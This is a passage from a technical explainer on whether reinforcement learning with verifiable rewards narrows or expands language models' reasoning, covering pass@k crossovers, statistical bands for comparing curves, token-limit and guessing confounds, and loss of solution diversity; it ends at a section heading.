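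AceReason-Nemotron was trained with reinforcement learning from a distilled 7B model. Its developers reported that it solved four AIME24 problems that the starting model had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model further, and it solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. If its success rate on the fourth problem is 1 in 5,120, it would solve that problem within 64 attempts only about 1% of the time.

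Its successor, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), reports no crossover in the range tested. Reinforcement learning raised pass@k above that of the fine-tuned starting model at every k from 8 to 128. On AIME 2025 the lead shrank from 8.3% at k = 8 to 1.2% at k = 128, which the report attributes to the small range of possible answers. On LiveCodeBench V6 it was still 5% at k = 128. The curves might cross at a larger k, but a trained model can keep a clear lead with more than 100 attempts on tasks whose answers are hard to guess.

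### How likely the trained answers were under the base model

The second finding relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For an answer of L tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log P(token | the problem and all earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean it gave the tokens lower probabilities on average. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and had Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version write 16 answers to each. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was similar to its perplexity on the more predictable of its own answers. In a second check, on ten problems and three stages of training, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell as training progressed.

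Both results would be expected if training made the model concentrate on text that the base model already favoured. But perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a single step that the base model would hardly ever take. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of an answer's 1,000 tokens, which gives a perplexity of 1.11. If one of those tokens introduces the key idea of the proof and instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, although the base model is about 900,000 times less likely to write the answer.

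A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a trained model can also lower its average perplexity by often repeating parts of the question, because those tokens are almost perfectly predictable. Another commenter gave OpenAI's o4-mini a small scripting task and measured how well an older base model, gpt-4-base, predicted the answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.90 (a perplexity of about 2.5), compared with −1.87 (about 6.5) for text that gpt-4-base itself wrote in response to the same question. The commenter considered o4-mini clearly more capable than a GPT-4-level model, so low perplexity does not show that two models have the same abilities.

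The choice of problems also limits the evidence. Correct answers to problems that the base model almost never solves would be the most informative, since new reasoning would have to appear there, but two randomly chosen problems may not include any that hard.

### What reweighting would mean

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without truncation a base model can in principle write any text. The claim that a base model already contains a solution is therefore informative only if the solution's probability is large enough to matter. Yue and colleagues accept this and argue that, given millions of samples, training might find a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000 but is extremely unlikely to find one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Most of the solutions in their experiments appeared within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is well within the range that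 training can reach.

Reweighting can still make a large practical difference when a task has many steps. The LessWrong discussion gives the example of a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, each of which the base model gets right half the time. The base model's chance of completing the task is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so 1,024 attempts would be unlikely to include a complete solution even though each correct step is common. If training raised the success rate per step to 0.95, the chance would be 36%. A commenter objected in reply that this kind of improvement still reaches a ceiling once every step is reliable.

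The base model can also overtake the trained model at large k when training has added new abilities. In the two-problem example, suppose a third problem had a success rate of zero before training and 0.5 afterwards. At k = 256, the trained model would solve an average of 2.12 of the three problems (1.12 from the first two and 1 from the third), against the base model's 1.99. With two more problems like problem 2, the base model would be ahead again. Because the total at large k combines gains on some problems with losses on others, the models have to be compared problem by problem to find out whether there were any gains.

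Yue and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, and say that larger models or more training data could change the outcome. They explain the limit they observed by pointing out that a language model has vastly more possible moves than a Go player. Training can find rewarded answers only because the base model already writes sensible text. This reliance also keeps training close to what the base model would write, because samples that stray far from it are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

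### The contrast with distillation

To see whether distillation has the same limit as reinforcement training, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three models derived from it: an instruction-tuned version, the reinforcement-trained Oat-Zero, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested.

This shows that the 7B model's size and design do not set the limit, since the same network could solve more problems after different training. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a much larger model trained with a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of what the student learned may have come from the teacher's reinforcement learning. Testing this would require distilling from the teacher before and after that training and comparing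 the students at large k.

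## Telling a real crossover from a measurement error

Two pass@k curves can cross even if training has not made any solution rarer. The base model may reach right answers by guessing, the token limit may cut off more of one model's answers than the other's, or the crossing may be due to chance. Researchers have tested all three explanations since 2025 and found that they don't account for some crossovers.

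### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have p = 0.001 on every problem and would solve 64% of them within 1,024 attempts. Language models guess better than that because they can rule out most of the numbers. Guessing also helps a model more when its wrong answers vary. A base model that spreads its errors over dozens of numbers is more likely to hit the right one by chance than a trained model that gives the same wrong answer almost every time.

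Yue and colleagues checked by hand for correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. They took the GSM8K problems that a model had solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and read every solution that ended in the right answer. At least one solution was valid for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME24, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, excluding an ambiguous seventh problem, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

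Guessing therefore accounted for few of the solved GSM8K problems, and the number was about the same for the base and trained models. The AIME24 counts are too small to support much of a conclusion. In one comparison the base model led by only four problems, so one or two problems solved by luck would matter.

A single valid solution shows that a model can solve a problem, but not that its pass@k curve is at the right height. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 1% of attempts, and nine in ten of those right answers are reached by luck rather than by a valid solution. Its pass@128 on that problem is 0.72, but the chance of at least one valid solution in 128 attempts is only 0.12.

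With enough attempts, lucky guesses can account for all the remaining gains. When Wu and colleagues extended their AIME 2025 run from 1,024 to 13,312 samples, every newly solved problem was solved by a lucky guess. With that many attempts, even the random program would produce the correct answer to nearly every AIME problem.

Multiple-choice tests are even worse. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) used five-option questions about gene editing, on which random guessing gives a pass@10 of 0.89. Their trained 7B model stayed ahead of its starting model as k grew, but the curves of the trained and starting 1.5B models crossed. They suggest that small models may lack the capacity to gain both accuracy and diversity. But the trained 1.5B model could also have fallen behind just because it kept choosing the same option each time it answered a question.

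Guessing cannot explain every crossover, since the pattern also appeared on programming problems.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k is the wrong measure. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are both correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it. The base model overtook the trained model when only final answers were judged, but the trained model led at every k up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct.

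The result depends on the judge, an 8B model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose reliability Wen and colleagues confirmed with manual checks. Even small error rates matter at large k. If a model reaches the right answer by luck in 20 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, the problem has a 64% chance of being counted as solved. The judge may also reject valid solutions that are untidy or skip steps, which would hurt a base model more. The errors could therefore favour either the base model or the trained one. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

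They also offer a theoretical reason why rewarding only the final answer should improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average scores under GRPO are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound attempts score +1.46 on average and unsound ones −0.36. Training favours sound reasoning whenever α is larger than β.

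The proof assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers, which are rare on the hardest problems. If the only right answer in a group was reached by luck, training reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect better reasoning on average, but the model could still do worse on problems where correct solutions are rare, which are the ones that matter at large k.

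### Answers that hit the token limit

An answer that reaches the token limit before stating its result counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, measured how much this matters for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reinforcement-trained mathematics model, and the distilled model it started from, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Both answered the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. The leads are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that the starting model was ahead:

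| Token limit | Cut off, starting model | Cut off, DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Curves cross at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | no crossing |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | k = 27 |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | k = 15 |

The pass@k curves do not cross when answers are limited to 8k tokens. At 16k they cross, but by so little that chance could explain it, and at 32k the crossover is statistically supported. More than half of DeepScaleR's apparent lead at k = 1 under the 8k limit disappears when both models can write longer answers.

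The token limit in an evaluation lowers the starting model's score more than the trained model's, because the starting model's answers are longer and less focused. Reinforcement learning also has a token limit, and an answer that exceeds it normally earns no reward, so training favours answers that finish in time. The evaluation limit can therefore hide a crossover. Suppose the starting model has p = 0.02 on a hard problem and the trained model has p = 0.015. With 64 attempts, the starting model solves it 73% of the time and the trained model 62%. If a tighter limit cuts off half of the starting model's correct answers and none of the trained model's, the starting model drops to 47%, below the trained model's 62%.

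On programming problems, a tight token limit had the opposite effect. Yang tested DeepScaleR and ProRL-1.5B, which were trained from the same starting model, ProRL-1.5B for much longer, on 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With an 8k-token limit, both did better than the starting model on the first attempt, and the results did not support a crossover. A 2k-token limit cut off 50% of the starting model's answers and 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers, and both trained models did significantly worse than the starting model at every k up to 64.

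Raising the token limit does not help a model that never stops writing. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a true base model, failed to finish 78% of its answers with a limit of 8k tokens and 77% with a limit of 32k, and its accuracy did not improve. Its reinforcement-trained versions stayed ahead at every k up to 128, so the lack of a crossover may reflect the base model's inability to stop more than its mathematical ability.

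Answers cut off at the token limit explain little of the results for the larger Qwen models that Yue and colleagues compared. In Yang's tests, the 7B, 14B and 32B base models reached an 8k-token limit in at most 2% of their answers, and the original comparison allowed a higher limit of 16,384 tokens.

### Why neighbouring points share their luck

Experimenters draw one set of answers per problem and calculate the whole pass@k curve from it, so the points on the curve are not independent. Published plots often show the base model ahead at dozens of consecutive values of k, but this is less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would be. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 128 samples. The unbiased estimator then gives it a pass@k of k/128 on that problem, which is 0.39 at k = 50, 0.40 at k = 51 and 1 at k = 128. If that one success was a fluke, it raises the entire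 right-hand side of the curve.

Separate error bars at each k are not enough to rule out a chance crossover. Each 95% bar is right 95% of the time at its own k, but a reader who scans 128 values for a crossing has more chances to find a false one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, treats the 128 values as if each could go wrong separately, and would widen the bars from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors. That is too strict, because the estimates at neighbouring values of k nearly always err together.

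### A band for the whole curve

Yang works with the difference between the two models on the same problems. For problem i, let d_i(k) be the trained model's estimated pass@k minus the base model's. Over m problems, the difference curve is

D(k) = (1/m) Σ_i d_i(k)

Because both models answer the same problems, much of the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others cancels out.

To find out how far the whole curve could be off, a computer attaches a random number from a bell curve to each problem. It multiplies the problem's deviation from the average, d_i(k) − D(k), by that number at every k, and adds up the results over all problems. This gives one simulated error curve. Since a problem keeps the same random number at every k, neighbouring simulated errors rise and fall together, as the real ones do. The computer repeats this 4,000 times and notes the largest error on each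 curve, measured in standard errors. If 95% of these maxima are below c, the band is

D(k) ± c × (standard error at k)

and it contains the whole true curve about 95% of the time. For DeepScaleR c was about 2.55, well below the 3.5 of the Bonferroni correction.

The band shows a crossover if it lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k. It also gives a range for the first k at which the trained model is actually behind. If the band stays above zero up to k = 10 and is first below zero at k = 61, that k is between 11 and 61. It need not be the k at which the plotted curves meet.

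### Public models tested again

Yang applied the band to nine public reinforcement-trained models at token limits between 3k and 16k, with up to 256 samples for each of the 1,000 problems. Four of the nine were SimpleRLZoo models that Yue and colleagues had relied on. In the plotted curves, all four fell behind their base models at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the 7B Qwen model met the criterion. Its band fell below zero only from k = 114, and by less than 0.1 percentage points. After Yang corrected for the number of models tested, none of the nine met the criterion.

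The test often misses small losses, so a failed test is not evidence that there is no crossover. In simulations of ProRL at a 16k limit, the test detected a loss of the estimated size 21% of the time. Raising that rate to 80% would take 8,000 problems instead of 1,000. The re-test also used a different collection of problems, half from MATH500 and half from DeepScaleR's training data. On these problems, the 32B base model led by 2.1 points at k = 128, compared with about 9 points on Minerva in the original study. The published crossovers may well be real, but curves that cross on a plot are weaker evidence for them than they appear to be.

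More problems help far more than more samples per problem. The variance of the difference curve is

Var D(k) = (1/m) × (variation between problems + sampling noise within problems)

Adding problems reduces both the sampling noise and the error from the choice of problems, while adding samples per problem reduces only the sampling noise. Under a strict threshold, a test with 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model would detect DeepScaleR's estimated loss at 16k 88% of the time. A test with 1,000 problems and 512 samples per problem from each model would use the same total of about a million answers but detect the loss only 49% of the time.

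### Two crossovers on 1,060 new problems

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. None was multiple-choice. Four reinforcement-trained models and their distilled starting models gave 128 answers to each, with a limit of 32k tokens. The leads are again in percentage points:

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | First real loss |
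|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | k = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | k = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | none supported |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | none supported |

Both 1.5B models have a certified crossover, and both results hold after correcting for testing four models. The losses are small, at 21 or 22 problems out of 1,060.

The token limit cannot have caused these two crossovers, because it mainly held back the starting model, which hit the limit in 7.8% of its answers. The trained models hit it in under 1% of theirs. Even if 83% of the failed answers that were cut off had been correct, the band would still certify DeepScaleR's crossover. With a larger share, the starting model would be about as good as DeepScaleR on the first attempt, so DeepScaleR would have no early lead to lose. On the 647 problems where each model hit the limit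 in at most 5% of its answers, the band still certified a crossover, with the first real loss between k = 3 and 25. On the 342 problems where neither model ever hit the limit, the loss was too small to certify.

The 7B results are less conclusive. AceReason led throughout, but its lead was certain only up to k = 33, and either model might lead beyond 128 attempts. The four models also differ in their training data and methods, so comparing them does not establish that size makes the difference.

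### Controlled runs to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method, so Yang trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems. Three of these used groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers, and the fourth used groups of 4 with a KL penalty a tenth as strong. The fifth version used supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 of those problems that came with reference solutions.

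All six models gave 256 answers to each of 3,000 new problems. Every model then gave 4,096 fresh answers to each of the 700 problems that at least one model had solved eight times or fewer. The other 2,300 problems needed no more sampling because every model was practically certain to solve them at large k.

| Training | Base model first ahead at | Trained minus base at k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | k = 214 | −10 problems |
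| GRPO, groups of 8 | k = 178 | −17 problems |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | k = 234 | −16 problems |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker penalty | k = 216 | −14 problems |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never | +24 problems |

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. The band excludes zero after the crossover only for groups of 8, where the first real loss falls between k = 95 and 791. Even for groups of 8, the band includes zero again at k = 4,096, so the loss there is less certain than the loss before it. Four runs with the same outcome are more convincing than one, though all four share a base model and test problems.

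The fine-tuned model was ahead at every k, but it gained less on the first attempt, 12 points compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of 8. The comparison is not quite even, because the reference solutions gave the fine-tuned model information that the GRPO models had to find without them. Experiments by Dang and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can lower pass@k at large k.

These runs also tested whether a statistical model fitted to 256 answers per problem could predict the result at 4,096. It located the GRPO crossovers fairly well, at k = 196 to 321, but at k = 4,096 it wrongly put GRPO with groups of 4 ahead of the base model and the fine-tuned model behind the base model. A problem with a 0.001 chance of success per attempt and one with a 0.00001 chance will both usually show no success in 256 attempts, but within 4,096 attempts a model solves the first 98% of the time and the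 second only 4%.

### Trained models reported to stay ahead

ProRL's developers argued in 2025 that long reinforcement learning on varied problems expands what a model can solve. Yang's tests do not support this for competition mathematics. At a 16k limit, ProRL's curve crossed its starting model's at k = 56, but this crossover lacked statistical support. The crossover on the new problems at a 32k limit did have statistical support.

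ProRL may still have improved on its starting model in some ways. Within 128 attempts, it solved 11 of the new problems that the starting model missed, but missed 33 that the starting model solved. The starting model may have missed some of the 11 only by chance. The re-test covered only mathematics and code, so gains on other kinds of problem remain possible.

Wu and colleagues compared Polaris-4B-Preview with Qwen3-4B, the model it was trained from, on AIME 2025. They drew 128 samples per problem from each model, with long reasoning and up to 96,000 tokens of context, so cut-off answers are unlikely to explain the results. Polaris led at every k, though the gap narrowed as k increased. Qwen3-4B caught up only when they pooled its answers across temperatures from 0 to 1.4. Each model then failed on three of the 30 problems, and both failed on two of the same ones.

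Pooling also added attempts, as it did in their main comparison. If each temperature had its own 128 samples, as the design suggests, Qwen3-4B had more than ten times as many attempts as Polaris. With only 30 problems, a lead of one or two problems could also be chance. And 128 attempts may be too few for a crossover to appear, since the GRPO models in the controlled runs led until k was near 200.

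Adding a few solutions from a teacher model to reinforcement learning gave the largest reported gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method with three rounds. Each round starts by sampling 256 answers per training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, the model is fine-tuned on those solutions, and GRPO follows. Across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

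Models trained with the method gained more problems than they lost. The starting models had failed on 538 problems within 256 attempts per problem, counting each model separately, and the trained models solved 226 of these. But the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

Part of this gain is probably small-scale distillation. The paper has no comparison with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, which would help separate the effect of distillation from that of reinforcement learning.

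The starting models' scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical reasoning, solved only 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt and 78% within 256 attempts. Cut-off or badly formatted answers could produce these scores, but the paper doesn't report a token limit or the share of answers that reached it. If many answers were cut off, some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

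### A checklist for reading a pass@k plot

- Look for the token limit and the share of answers that each model failed to finish. If the shares differ by more than a few points, the comparison needs repeating at a higher limit.
- Work out how often a random guess would succeed within the largest k. For answers that are easy to guess, someone should have read the reasoning on the problems with the fewest successes.
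- Convert the gap at large k into a number of problems.
- Ask for a band on the difference between the models that holds at all k together. Separate error bars on two curves cannot establish a crossover.
- If the band includes zero, check how many problems the benchmark has before concluding that the models are equal.
- Disregard any part of a curve beyond the number of answers actually drawn per problem.
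- Check that both models had the same number of attempts, including any pooled across temperatures, and that the chosen temperature suits both.
- Find out what the "base" model had already learned, and whether the trained model saw solutions written by a person or a stronger model.

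## Which solutions training makes rare

Training can narrow a model's answers in three ways. The model may stop solving a problem, keep solving it but stop using one of the methods that work, or keep every method and vary only its wording less. The prime-testing task from the Codex study shows the difference:

| What becomes rare | Example | Effect on pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct answer | Hardly any program passes the unit tests | Falls |
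| A correct method | Every program tries divisors up to the square root | None |
| A way of wording an answer | Every program names its input n | None |

Losing a method can matter even when it doesn't lower pass@k. A user may want alternatives, and a method that isn't needed for one problem may be the only one that works on another.

### Rare or gone

A solution that never appears in an experiment may have become rare rather than impossible. If training lowers the success rate per attempt from 0.01 to 0.0001, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%. At the lower rate, the chance of at least one success in 30,000 attempts is still about 95%.

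If a model fails all n attempts, sampling can only put an upper limit on its success rate. A rate above about 3/n is implausible, because a model with that rate would succeed at least once in n attempts 95% of the time. For 256 attempts, the limit is about 0.012.

### Equal problems, opposite outcomes

Yang examined which problems produced the crossovers that passed the statistical test in the previous section. The most striking result came from two AIME 2024 problems that the distilled 1.5B starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL, which was trained from that model, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in 0.

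Sampling noise cannot explain the gap. In the two halves of ProRL's answers, 53 and 52 out of 64 were correct on one problem, and none were correct on the other. The starting model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. Its true success rates on the two problems may have differed, but both were probably between 6% and 18%.

This contradicts a common account of RLVR, in which training makes fairly easy problems easier and hard problems harder. Under that account, two problems with the same success rate before training should have similar rates afterwards. Yang tested this prediction on 20 combinations of models and tasks and rejected it in all 20. On average, training even raised the success rate on hard problems.

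Training can raise a model's mean success rate and still lower its pass@k at large k. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.01 on each of two problems, and training raises one to 0.08 and lowers the other to zero. The mean success rate quadruples, but pass@256 across the two problems falls from 0.92 to 0.50.

### Locked on a wrong answer

ProRL failed all 128 attempts on 33 of the 1,060 competition problems (3.1%), although the starting model had solved each of those 33 at least once. DeepScaleR also had 33 such problems. Yang calls these problems "locked" and finds that they make up 2% to 3% of the problems for every pair of models whose curves cross.

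Yang points out that the crossovers disappear when the locked problems are left out. This had to happen, because the trained model's lead at k = 128 is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of locked ones, which cannot be negative without the locked problems. A more informative control left out the 33 hardest problems that the starting model had solved, regardless of how the trained model did on them. The crossovers remained, so the losses did not simply fall on the hardest problems.

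Some of the problems that the trained models never solved were probably missed by chance. The starting model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these, and ProRL never solved 44%. But a model with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 128 would also fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time. The improvement on the other problems is clearer, since the trained models' median success rate on them was seven times the starting model's.

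The wrong answers are better evidence that something changed. More than 99% of the answers to locked problems finished normally and stated a result, and a check found no correct answers that the verifier had missed. A single wrong result accounted for 51% to 58% of the answers, compared with 32% on other problems of similar difficulty. In half of the cases, that result was also the starting model's most common wrong result.

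One olympiad problem involves overlapping corner regions, and accounting for the overlap leads to the correct answer, 179/250. DeepScaleR or ProRL could identify the overlap, then express doubt and return to the simpler calculation that ignores it, which gives 89/125. The trained model gave this wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts.

To test whether a better start would help, Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution written by the starting model. The test used nine problems that were especially hard for ProRL and sampled 32 continuations from each opening. None of the 288 continuations succeeded after 128 correct tokens, and only 0.7% did after 512. After 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, 17% succeeded, and five problems were still never solved. On these problems, ProRL departed from correct reasoning later in the solution as well as at the start.

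Yang sampled more answers to 22 problems that had gone unsolved under a 16k-token limit. Thirteen remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each, including 2,048 without top-p truncation. This puts their success rates below about 0.0007 but does not show that they are zero.

### Problems gained and lost

Training can add solutions to some problems while removing them from others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes over the training set), then drew 256 answers to each of 976 problems from other benchmarks. The base model had solved 711 of these problems and missed 265. The trained model solved 38 of the 265 but missed 152 of the 711.

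A single correct answer is weak evidence of a change. If a problem's success rate stays the same, each correct answer is equally likely to come from the base model's 256 samples or the trained model's. The probability that all of them come from the trained model is 50% for one correct answer and about 3% for five. The counts below show how many correct answers support each gain or loss:

| Correct answers from the model that solved the problem | Problems gained | Problems lost |
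|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Losses outnumber gains, which is strong evidence of a net loss, since the two would be about equally common if training had changed nothing. The evidence for new abilities is weaker because only three gains rest on five or more correct answers, and a few such cases could arise by chance among hundreds of problems.

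Chen, Zheng and colleagues also report that 134 of the 265 missed problems were solved at one or more of six checkpoints during training. But each checkpoint added another 256 attempts, which would have solved some of these problems even without training. They are right that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains, but how many of the gains were real cannot be determined from these counts.

They attribute the losses to most training updates going to problems the model can already solve. Training samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate has about a one in 10^15 chance of failing 256 times in a row. An update that makes the model more reliable on that problem therefore cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still make answers to other problems less varied.

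A model that succeeds once in eight attempts may have been lucky, so its true success rate may be below 1/8. Even in a calculation that allows for this, a problem with no successes could raise pass@256 about 32 times as much as a problem with one. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on groups without a correct answer, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. With no correct answers to reward, training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely.

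Much of the drop in pass@256 came after pass@1 had nearly stopped improving. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. These results come from one run per training method on a single 7B model, so the size of the effect may differ in other runs or models.

### Measuring lost methods

To count methods, a verifier has to tell them apart. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench, whose verifier reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution mode it belongs to. It has five kinds of task:

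| Task | What counts as a different mode |
|---|---|
| Colour a graph so that neighbours differ | A different valid colouring |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic (Countdown) | A different calculation, ignoring the order of terms |
| Write a Python function that returns divisors | A different set of returned values |
| Solve an equation step by step (MathIR) | A different sequence of equations |
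| Choose ingredients for a snack (PantryPlan) | A different set of ingredients |

For example, 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 / 3 are two different modes for making 18 from 3, 6 and 9, but 9 + 6 + 3 is the same mode as 3 + 6 + 9. Two Python programs that look different count as one mode if they return the same divisors, so ModeBench would not distinguish the three prime-testing methods in the Codex study.

The diversity measure considers only correct answers. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use mode c, then

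diversity = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use different modes. If three modes have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, diversity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If the shares change to 90%, 10% and 0%, it falls to 0.18.

The number of distinct correct answers in a sample can rise even when diversity falls, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to count. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and its correct answers are split equally among three modes. Eight samples contain an average of 0.71 distinct correct modes. After training, the model is right 90% of the time, but 90% of its correct answers use one mode and 10% use another. The average count rises to 1.53, although diversity, the chance that two random correct answers use different modes, falls from 0.67 to 0.18.

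d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning algorithms on each of the five tasks. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it did so on as few as 22.

Diversity can be measured only on problems with at least two correct answers, so a rise in accuracy can change which problems count. To rule this out as the cause of a fall in diversity, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem on the graph and PantryPlan tasks and compared the same problems before and after training. Diversity fell in all 30 Dr. GRPO runs across three small models. The models wrote short answers without reasoning, so the results may not apply to the methods used in long mathematical solutions.

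Seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also concentrated their answers on few modes. On the first three difficulty levels, they got 99.1% of answers right but had an average diversity of 0.23. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a diversity of 0.57 but got 27% of answers right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct answers to each of 128 graph problems, but each set of eight contained an average of 1.16 different colourings.

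Sampling more answers recovered few of the missing modes. In 512 answers per Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol produced between one and four of several hundred valid sets of returned values. These results do not show that RLVR caused the concentration, because the frontier models were not compared with their base versions. Another possible cause is that a model may use the same systematic procedure every time, such as giving each vertex the first available colour.

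### What the ideal training objective would preserve

RLVR rewards every correct answer equally, so it may seem surprising that some become rarer than others. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, write the usual training objective as

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π is the trained model's distribution over answers, π_base is the base model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_base) over the trained model's answers.

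For one problem, the objective is the sum over all answers y of

π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_base(y))]

where r(y) is the reward. Now define

π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the distributions are identical. The best possible trained model is therefore π*.

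Every correct answer has a reward of 1, so ideal training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, exp(1/β) / Z. If one correct method was three times as common as another before training, it is still three times as common afterwards. The total success rate also cannot fall. Ideal training would therefore not make the model lose problems it could solve before, or concentrate its correct answers on fewer methods.

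### Why common methods pull ahead

Real training does not jump to this optimum. It takes many small steps, and those steps can favour the method that is already more common. Consider a model with one logit for each of three answers, two correct and one wrong. Without a KL penalty, a small gradient step changes each logit in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − p)

where p is the current success rate. If the two correct methods have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the first method's logit rises three times as fast. This widens the gap, and the next step widens it further. Following these steps gives:

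| Stage | Method A | Method B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Ideal optimum with β = 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Gradient training to 86% accuracy | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gradient training to 95% accuracy | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Method B appears in more samples at 86% accuracy than it did in the base model, although its share of correct answers has fallen from 25% to 4%. A drop in diversity therefore doesn't always mean a method has become harder to sample. But if training continues to 95% accuracy, method B also becomes less common in absolute terms. In this toy case, as in the overtraining study, late training adds little accuracy and further reduces how often a rare solution appears.

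d'Aliberti and colleagues describe the same feedback and note that it becomes hard to reverse. Once a method is rare, it seldom appears among the sampled answers, so training seldom reinforces it. Random sampling adds another source of loss, because a method that happens to be missing from several groups gets no reinforcement while its competitors do.

A stronger KL penalty can slow this drift if the initial model produced varied solutions. On PantryPlan, a penalty of β = 0.3 kept a small model's diversity at 0.93, close to its initial 0.91, with a pass@8 of 83%. On MathIR, the same penalty reduced pass@8 to 21% and preserved little diversity. The right strength depends on the task, and no penalty can preserve methods that the initial model did not use.

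### How training on one problem harms another

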